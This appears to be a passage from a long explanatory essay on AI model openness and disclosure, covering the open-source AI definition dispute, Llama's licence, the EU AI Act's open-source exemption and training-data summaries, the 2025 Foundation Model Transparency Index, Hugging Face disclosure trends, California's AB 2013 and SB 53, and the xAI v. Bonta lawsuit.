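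In the hospital case, neither side wants hospitals to publish patient records, and both can accept a diagnostic model trained on those records. They disagree about whether to call that model open source or free.

### Does the definition ask too much?

Meta also objected to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) quotes a company spokesperson saying there is "no single open source AI definition", because earlier definitions do not cover the complexity of current models.

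A developer that releases weights under a permissive licence gives away the most expensive part of the work, and users can run and alter the result as they please. Zhou's own proposal to Debian called such releases generous. Yet under the initiative's definition, that developer can no more call its model "open source" than one that released the weights for research only. The initiative responds that users of open-source software should have the same ability to change it as its original developers, and weights alone don't provide that. A user who wants to remove a category of text and train the model again needs to know what the text was.

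Meta had a weaker case for Llama in particular, because its licence also restricts what people may do with the weights. Under the April 2024 licence for Llama 3, anyone may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model without paying, subject to several conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.
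- Nobody may use Llama 3 or its output to improve another large language model, apart from models derived from Llama 3.
- A product that uses the model must display "Built with Meta Llama 3", and the name of any distributed model that someone trained with it must begin with "Llama 3".
- Users must follow a policy that rules out, among other things, military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure.

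The threshold applied only to user numbers on the release date, so it affected a handful of very large companies but not start-ups that grew past it later. The ban on improving other models affected many more people, including academic researchers. Either restriction conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without permission. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, announced an updated licence for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models.

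Critics call it "openwashing" when a company markets a product as open but withholds the permissions or materials that the word implies. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* makes this charge against Meta and notes that the dispute predates the AI definition. The Decoder's *Meta accused of "open washing" AI models, clashing with open-source purists* adds a possible motive, since regulators may treat open-source models more leniently. The initiative cannot enforce its definition because, as Kühn notes, it never secured a trademark on "open source". Public criticism seems to have had some effect. In April 2025 Euronews reported, in an article excerpted by the Open Source Initiative, that Meta was calling its Llama 4 models open weight instead of open source.

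### Grades of release

Models that fail a yes-or-no definition of open source can still differ greatly in how open they are. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, but not their training data, under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification regardless of how many users the licensee has. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, went much further with OLMo 3 in November 2025, releasing the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had taken a similar approach in September 2025 with Apertus, which they trained on publicly available data, and they released scripts for rebuilding the dataset.

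| What the developer releases | Example | Licence | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted service only | GPT-6 Astra | No licence to the weights | Not stated, and outsiders cannot count them | Not stated | Broad description |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 Community License | 8.03 billion | "15T+" | "Publicly available", sources not named |
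| Weights under a permissive licence, without the data | gpt-oss-120b | Apache 2.0 | About 117 billion | "Trillions" | Main subjects named, sources not named |
| Weights, code and data | OLMo 3 32B | Apache 2.0 | About 32 billion | About 6 trillion | Available to download |
| Weights, code and data | Apertus 70B | Apache 2.0 | About 70 billion | 15 trillion | Public sources, with scripts to rebuild the dataset |

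How permissively a developer licenses a model is separate from how much it discloses about the training data. The gpt-oss licence is much more permissive than Llama 3's, but OpenAI is vaguer than Meta about the number of training tokens.

As Apertus shows, scripts can rebuild a public dataset only while its sources remain available, and the Open Source Initiative acknowledges that links break and pages disappear. A stored copy, like OLMo 3's, avoids this problem, but its publisher takes on the legal risk of redistributing the data.

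In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

The Model Openness Framework, which a group at the Linux Foundation published in 2024, replaces the single test with three classes. Each class includes everything in the one below it, and developers must release the components under suitable open licences.

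| Class | Main components |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card and data card |
| II, Open Tooling | Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | Class II, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate weights and a research paper |

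Even the lowest class requires a data card, which describes a dataset's origin and contents. Weights released with a single sentence about "publicly available" text would not meet that requirement. Llama 3 also fails to meet the licence requirement. OLMo 3 is the kind of release Class I describes.

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* notes that the Open Source Initiative drew on the Linux Foundation's work. However, the initiative accepts a description of the data when a developer cannot legally share it, while the foundation's Class I requires the datasets themselves. A medical model with excellent documentation and private records could therefore count as open source but still be limited to Class II. The framework makes openwashing harder because a developer has to specify which components it has released. But it covers only whether those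 components exist and how they are licensed, so an inaccurate data card would still count as a released component.

### The exemption in EU law

The open-source label has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the conditions for the exemption.

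First, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include a limit to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, and a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users. Llama 3's 700-million-user clause is of this last kind. A licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict high-risk uses.

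That allowance puts the EU at odds with both sides of the dispute over data. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose". The Free Software Foundation objects to use restrictions on principle. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree* quotes an April 2026 post in which the foundation argues that such terms do nothing to give users control, and that users would need the complete training inputs, among other things, to have it. BLOOM has the type of licence the foundation was criticising. Depending on how proportionate its restrictions are, it could conceivably satisfy the Commission on this point while failing the two organisations' tests.

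The provider must also not make money from access to the model. Charging commercial users while academics pay nothing counts as monetisation, and so does offering the model only through the provider's own website with paid access or advertisements. Optional paid support is acceptable. The Commission also counts collecting personal data as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security. This could affect download pages like Llama 3's, where Meta asks for contact information before it grants access.

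Finally, the provider must publish the weights, information on the architecture, and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. This requirement does not cover the training data or training code, so a model like gpt-oss can meet the EU's conditions on licence and publication without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

A provider that qualifies for the exemption does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build the model into their products, and a provider based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring rights holders' opt-outs from data mining, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission keeps these two duties because an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal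 substantial information" about the training data. The exemption thus takes little information away from the public, since the technical documentation would have gone to authorities on request and the training summary is still published.

The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers have the full set of duties regardless of licence. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, so whether a provider qualifies for the exemption can depend on the parameter and token counts that many developers withhold.

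Some models are easy to place relative to the 1e25 FLOP threshold. Apertus 70B comes to about 6.3e24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, which is below it, and Llama 3.1 405B is well above it at 3.8e25. OpenAI says only that gpt-oss-120b was trained on "trillions" of tokens, but that is enough to place it below the threshold. With about 5 billion active parameters, the model would have needed more than 300 trillion pretraining tokens to reach 1e25 FLOP, many times the largest count that DeepSeek or Meta has reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much harder to place. Its pretraining comes to 9.7e24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold, and that figure leaves out attention, the training of the specialist models and the rest of post-training.

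## Surveys of developers' disclosure

It is hard to compare a dozen companies over several years by reading their system cards one at a time. The most thorough attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers, many of them at Stanford, have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many uses. The term covers all the language models discussed so far and image generators like Midjourney's.

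### How the index works

The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model, and each "yes" earns one point. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 "upstream" indicators about the data, computing and other resources behind a model, 30 about the model itself, and 36 "downstream" ones about how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

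Only a few indicators concern model size and training. One covers disclosure of the size of the training data, and another covers disclosure of the compute used in the final training run. The parameter count is part of an indicator called "basic model properties", which a company satisfies only if it also states the kinds of input and output, the components and the architecture.

For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering every question: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team used public documents to compile reports for six others it considered too significant to leave out. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 helped search for information, but on upstream topics it found almost nothing that the humans had missed.

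Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company received its draft scores and could reply with corrections or new information. The average score rose by 9.71 points at this stage, so it must have been about 31 before the companies replied.

### The 2025 scores

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points. The table gives each company's total and its results on the three groups of indicators closest to model size and training data.

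| Company and model | Weights | Total score | Model information | Data properties | Compute | Data size disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 | 75% | 40% | 100% | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 | 75% | 0% | 22% | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 0% | 0% | 11% | No |
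| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 39 | 0% | 0% | 11% | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 32 | 75% | 20% | 44% | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 75% | 20% | 22% | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 75% | 20% | 11% | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | No |
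| Average | | 40.69 | 38% | 15% | 26% | 5 of 13 |

(The paper gives two totals each for Anthropic, 46 and 43, and Meta, 31 and 28. Only the higher pair reproduces the reported average.)

The data properties are the size of the training data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider can access it, and whether the description is good enough for someone to rebuild it. Eight companies scored nothing on any of these. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored only for size.

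Under model information, six companies scored zero: Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The group has four indicators, and the paper reports how many companies satisfied three of them. Seven disclosed which other models theirs was derived from, five described the architecture in detail, and two published the time and compute the model needs for a standard task. Combined with the percentages in the table, these counts imply that six companies earned the remaining point, for basic properties including size. They are the five with open weights, plus Writer, which sells language models to businesses. So only one of the eight closed developers earned the point that covers the parameter count. (A company that stated the size but omitted the architecture would have missed it too.)

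Most companies disclosed less about compute than the 26% score suggests. Companies earned 30 of a possible 117 points, and 18 of those went to IBM and Writer. Another seven went to other companies for naming whoever supplied their computers, which for Google and xAI meant saying they used their own. On the remaining eight indicators, the other 11 companies earned five points in total. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run. The developers that disclosed least about compute were also those whose models had used the most, judging by Epoch AI's estimates.

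### What earns a point

Every indicator counts equally, so the total score is a poor guide to how much a developer discloses about model size and training. Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek overall, but on the 18 indicators for model information, data properties and compute, DeepSeek earned eight points and Anthropic one. Anthropic's lead comes from disclosures about risks, safeguards and usage policies.

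As with Google's crawler, a point shows only that a company disclosed something. Wan and colleagues don't describe checking whether answers are true, and two scorers would be just as likely to agree on a clearly reported token count if it were false.

A company can earn some points by explaining why it has no answer. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. Since 2025 the team has given the point if the developer says it lacks the information and names the company that holds it. The developer Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Writer had said it lacked this information from the businesses that deploy its models, which presumably earned it the point. The rule is fair to companies that depend on suppliers or customers, but it allows a company to get a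 perfect score without disclosing everything the score covers.

A lost point doesn't always mean the public knows less, either. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had used 16,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. For Llama 4 it reported 7.38 million hours on the newer H100 but not the number of chips, which the paper lists as a partial step backwards. The new figure is much more useful for estimating compute, because a chip count, like OpenAI's for Astra, leaves out the running time. If Meta's chips ran at the 330 trillion operations per second calculated earlier for DeepSeek-V3, the Llama 4 models took about 9e24 FLOP in total to train. DeepSeek also got no credit for disclosing training compute, although anyone can calculate the pretraining compute of V3, the model it built R1 from.

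### How much of the decline is real

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The 2025 edition covered a different set of companies, used different questions and collected answers in a different way, so the 17-point fall from 2024 can't be attributed entirely to companies disclosing less.

Only about a third of the 17-point fall in the average score came from the same companies scoring lower. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers, nine of which were scored again in 2025. Those nine averaged 49.2 in 2025, and the published changes in their scores imply an average of about 55 the year before, a fall of 5 or 6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60. By this arithmetic, the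 newcomers account for about half of the 17 points and the departures for about 3.

Even that third is not a clean measurement, because the indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were derived from older ones and 55 were new. Several were deliberately made stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in post-training. A company that published the same kind of information in both years could therefore have lost points.

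The share of contacted companies that agreed to write their own reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write reports often reveal information that was not public before. In 2024 they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise in scores from 2023, when the team had only searched public documents. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25.

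Some of that gap probably exists because the companies that declined to take part disclose less in general. Six indicators depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or terms of use, so the team should have found all the relevant information for every company. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. Six indicators are limited evidence, though.

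The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens with 6.00e23 FLOP. If both figures describe the same run of a dense model, the 6ND formula gives about 83 billion parameters. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure for its new flagship and stopped reporting energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

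In each of these cases, the company withheld information about a new model that it had disclosed for an older one. The paper presents them as examples, so they don't show how common the practice is. But they don't depend on any change in the scoring, and they come from some of the best-known developers. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years went down, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37, while the median company among the nine lost 5 or 6. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a summary by the researchers, mentions the change of criteria when it reports the averages. I think several large developers did become less open, but that 17 points greatly overstates how much the typical company changed.

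A company's score also depends heavily on which model counts as its flagship. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points when its flagship changed from an open-weight model to the closed Medium 3. Several companies release other models on different terms, but the index doesn't credit them for those models.

### Company choice

Scores on upstream indicators ranged from 0 out of 34 for Midjourney and Mistral to 34 for IBM. Wan and colleagues conclude that company choice explains much of this variation. They argue that pressures such as copyright lawsuits and competition might explain the low average, but these pressures affect the whole industry, and some companies still disclose nearly everything. The gap between IBM and Meta, for example, grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 a year later.

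The objection is that developers don't all face the same pressures. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the top three, sell mainly to other businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model. IBM advertises its models on this basis. Companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many upstream points as the rest. IBM and Writer also disclosed figures for fairly cheap models. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including only $2 million for the final pretraining run, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. A company that has spent far more on a training run may think it has more to lose by describing it.

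Business model can't fully explain the scores, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39. The scores do show that a company can publish its parameter count, token count and compute and stay in business, but the index has no data on whether doing so would hurt OpenAI or Google more than IBM.

### Training data on Hugging Face

The index covers 13 flagship models. The Hugging Face study by Longpre and colleagues, published in late 2025, covers a far larger group, the models that people download from the site. For each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025, the researchers took the 200 most downloaded models, which came to 2,875 different models and 49.6% of all downloads. Four trained annotators read the model cards and papers and gave each model one of four labels:

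- **Not disclosed:** no information about the datasets.
- **Partially disclosed:** only general information, such as "web data".
- **Disclosed, unavailable:** a detailed list of sources that the public cannot obtain.
- **Disclosed, available:** named datasets, with all the main ones public.

The results are shares of downloads, so models with more downloads count for more. The study doesn't list the partially disclosed share, so the figure shown here is 100% minus the other three shares.

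| Training data | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed, unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Partially disclosed (remainder) | 8.8% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

This trend is long and steep, and the researchers used one set of labels throughout, which was not true of the transparency index. But the mix of downloaded models changed a great deal. Before 2023, most downloads were of small models that classify text or turn it into numbers for searching, and their developers often trained them on well-known public datasets. Then image generators became popular, and hobbyists began to publish their own versions. Over the whole period, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37%, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Some of the decline in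 disclosure therefore comes from hobbyists who never documented their data rather than from companies that stopped doing so.

When someone adapts an existing model, the annotators consider only the data used for the adaptation, so a new version of a fully documented model counts as "not disclosed" if its card mentions no additional data. That could include quantized models, which are compressed to run on smaller computers with little or no new training data. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. If the annotators labelled all of them "not disclosed", the increase in quantized models would account for 8.4 of the 11.5 percentage points that label gained in the final year. Quantized models could explain very little of the larger rise before 2024, when they were still rare.

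Longpre and colleagues also conclude that in 2025, downloads of open-weight models overtook downloads of truly open-source models for the first time. But the "disclosed, available" category is stricter than the Open Source AI Definition about data and looser about training code, so the claim is better read as a comparison of models with and without public training data.

These findings are weak evidence about the largest models, because the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

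### Counts from 2026

The 2025 edition of the transparency index was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results as news. The index team chose the flagship models in May 2025, so the scores describe models several generations old, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. xAI's model card for Grok 4.6 discloses more about training than a score of zero on data would suggest.

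Stanford also publishes the AI Index, a separate yearly collection of AI statistics. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises the latest edition. Among the notable models the AI Index tracked for 2025, the most common form of release was access through a hosted service, and most developers withheld the training code. The AI Index also reports the fall from 58 to 40, but it takes that result from the transparency index, so it isn't independent evidence.

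Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases examined in August 2026 came with the data recipe that the Open Source AI Definition requires. The finding fits the best-known releases, though the sixteen presumably leave out releases like OLMo 3 and Apertus. It also agrees with the transparency index, in which IBM was the only one of five open-weight developers to describe its data well enough for outsiders to rebuild it.

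In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 13 providers about what happens after release. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) lists usage information, research on social effects and incident reports among the survey's topics, but not model size or training data. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". If a company gives its token count to a regulator in confidence, a survey of public documents will still record it as undisclosed.

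## What disclosure laws have brought out

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record their models' parameter counts and training compute. Regulators can request both figures, some business customers can request only the parameter count, and the public can request neither. The public does get a summary of the training data, which gives its size as one of three very wide ranges. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to publish the amount of training data and lets them give a range. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address the dangers of the most capable models and do not require parameter or token counts.

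| Document | Main readers | Parameter count | Amount of training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Everyone | No | One of three ranges for each kind of data | No |
| EU technical documentation (Annex XI) | Regulators, on request | Yes | Number of data points | Yes |
| California AB 2013 statement | Everyone | No | Number of data points, which may be a range | No |
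| SB 53 and RAISE Act reports | Everyone, with some reports to officials | No | No | No |

### What EU regulators can ask for

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a provider, the company that puts a model on the European market, must record in its technical documentation. The list includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the number and origin of the data points, the compute and time used for training, and the measured or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give the documentation on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and officials must keep it confidential. Annex XII covers what the provider must give to companies that build the model into their own products. This also includes the number of parameters, though providers may protect trade secrets.

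A regulator who has all of these figures can use the 6ND formula to check them against each other, as anyone can do for DeepSeek-V3. But a "data point" need not be a token, which complicates the check. A million web pages of 700 words each could count as a million data points if each page is one, or about a billion if each token is one, at 1.4 tokens per word.

Providers also have to notify the Commission when a model's training compute crosses 1e25 FLOP, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. They must do so within two weeks of the model crossing it or of learning that it will. The Act doesn't make the notification public, but it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list would suggest that its training compute exceeded the threshold but wouldn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models below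 the threshold. It would reveal very little about the model's size, because models of very different sizes can take the same compute to train.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta and DeepSeek do not yet have to publish a summary for Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek-V3. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers under these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

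### Three boxes for text

The Commission published the template for the public summary nine days before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes it as a "common minimal baseline". For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes:

- under 1 billion tokens
- between 1 billion and 10 trillion
- over 10 trillion

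The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times its lower limit, so GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion and OLMo 3's 6 trillion would all fall in it. The top band has no upper limit, so it would include both DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro, with 33 trillion. Hardly any language model of the past few years belongs in the bottom band. Even the training set that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 was more than 20 times that band's upper limit.

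The template has similar bands for images (with limits at 1 million and 1 billion) and for hours of audio and video (10,000 and 1 million). Providers may also write in an approximate size, which lets them be more precise than the bands.

The bands are wide partly by design. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the template as a careful balance between transparency and the protection of trade secrets, with different levels of detail for different sources of data. The summary also serves people who want to know about sources more than scale. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that its purpose is to make training data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights, especially under copyright and data protection law. For example, knowing whether a company trained on 12 trillion or 14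 trillion tokens doesn't help a novelist find out if it copied her books.

### What the companies ticked

The EU has no central register of these summaries, so each provider posts its own. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* collects them in a public, searchable dataset. In a snapshot of 11 models, six were in the top text band and five in the middle. Maynard observes that very different models often fall in the same band, while the questions about sources reveal real differences between providers.

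For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the top band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video. xAI did the same for Grok 4.5. In Maynard's dataset, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are also in the top text band, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 is in the middle one.

Google (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in a single summary that names eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a reader cannot tell whether Google used more data for some than for others. Google states that every later model in the family is based on Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't explain what "based on" involves. It could have continued training the same weights, or used Gemini 3 Pro's output to train a smaller model.

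OpenAI's answer to the same question about Astra is more useful. OpenAI states that the model is neither a modification nor a fine-tuned version of an earlier one. This suggests that OpenAI pretrained Astra from scratch and did not simply carry over its ten trillion or more tokens from a predecessor. By contrast, xAI built Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, the day the model was released. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries out of 100 for transparency and usefulness. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the general-information section, which contains the boxes for training-data size, 71 for transparency but only 48 for clarity, one component of the transparency grade.

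Other providers did worse, including some that publish exact token counts elsewhere. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives DeepSeek-V4's summary a D+ on both letter grades. The grades depend much more on how well a company describes its data than on whether it has published a token count.

Many summaries came late. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and new Mistral models after the duty took effect with only brief descriptions of their training data, far less detailed than the template requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Both summaries are labelled version 1, and both models were already on the market. OpenAI completed the summaries in the last week before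 the Commission could impose fines, which suggests that the threat of a penalty mattered more than the duty itself.

Some providers missed that date too. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that 20 of the 59 expected summaries were missing, either because they did not exist or because the lab could not find them. Mistral had published a summary by then but had not named its web crawlers, which the template requires.

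### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text of the statute, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, applies to any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. There is no minimum size, and Goodwin (2026), a law firm, warns that companies that substantially modify someone else's model may also have to comply. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers twelve topics:

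1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be "in general ranges", with estimates for datasets that keep changing
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
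8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers)
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

None of the topics concerns the size of the model, and only the third concerns the size of the training data. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, with its own count of data points and sample values. Those counts would have shown roughly how much of the training data was computer code or books, for example. The final law lets developers describe all their datasets together and give the number of data points as a range of any width.

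OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to publish statements, and each wrote one for all of its models. The table compares four answers from OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* with Anthropic's answers, as quoted in Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and audiovisual content | "Billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia content |
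| When collected | From about 2018, continuing | Refers to the system cards for public data; other collection is ongoing |
| When first used | 2021 | No date |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some of the data "may" include it | "May" include it, if it was present in the sources |

Johnston thinks "billions" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, because developers now train on many trillions of tokens. Four is about right if "billions" means a few billion. Six would imply at least a quadrillion tokens, far more than any developer has reported. Anthropic's answer isn't technically false, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but a reader who took it at face value would think that Anthropic used less text than OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020.

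Anthropic's statement refers to its system cards, but Johnston found no collection period in the one for Claude Opus 4.7, the latest public model at the time. He also noticed that the title of Anthropic's PDF still contained "DRAFT". An AI detector classified the whole text as machine-written, which would not matter much if the answers were specific. Even so, he found Anthropic's statement longer and in many ways more detailed than the other two he read, from OpenAI and xAI.

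OpenAI's dates are hard to reconcile with its other documents. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. Yet its GPT-3 paper, which describes the model's training data, was published in 2020. The 2021 date may refer only to systems that the law covers. OpenAI's EU summary for Astra says the web crawling began in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The oldest pages presumably came from somebody else's archive, although the template has a separate section for public datasets like Common Crawl. Readers would not have to guess at these explanations if the law required dates for each dataset, as the early draft of AB 2013 might have done.

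AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition, and that California's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. California also has no counterpart to Annex XI. The AI Office can request the supporting documentation if it doubts a size band in a public summary, but a Californian official who doubts "billions of tokens" would have to open an investigation.

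### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has also applied since the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. They mainly require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents promptly. Under SB 53, a developer that releases a frontier model must also publish details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and types of output. The law doesn't require the developer to disclose the parameter count or the number of training tokens to the public or to officials.

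If a company publishes a report on a model because SB 53 requires it, readers can infer that training took more than 1e26 FLOP, about ten times the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. By the 6ND formula, a model trained on 45 trillion tokens with that much compute would have at least 370 billion active parameters. The inference fails if the company also publishes such reports for smaller models, and it doesn't show how much compute went into post-training, which counts toward the 1e26 threshold.

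### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. PPC Land (2026) recounts that the company published a short statement about its training data the next day, which it said revealed no trade secrets. xAI feared that the state would demand more, and asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order to suspend enforcement against it until the case was over.

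xAI made three arguments. The first was that the law takes its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution, because publishing a trade secret destroys its value. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its January motion, quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI wrote that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. Its second argument was that the state was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. Its third was that the law was too vague to follow, since it does not define "dataset" or "data point".

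Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets might be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any. The company had acknowledged that many developers' datasets overlap, and had not claimed that its own were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing its secrets in a public complaint would have given them away, but courts have ways to keep evidence confidential, and xAI could have said in general terms what set its data apart.

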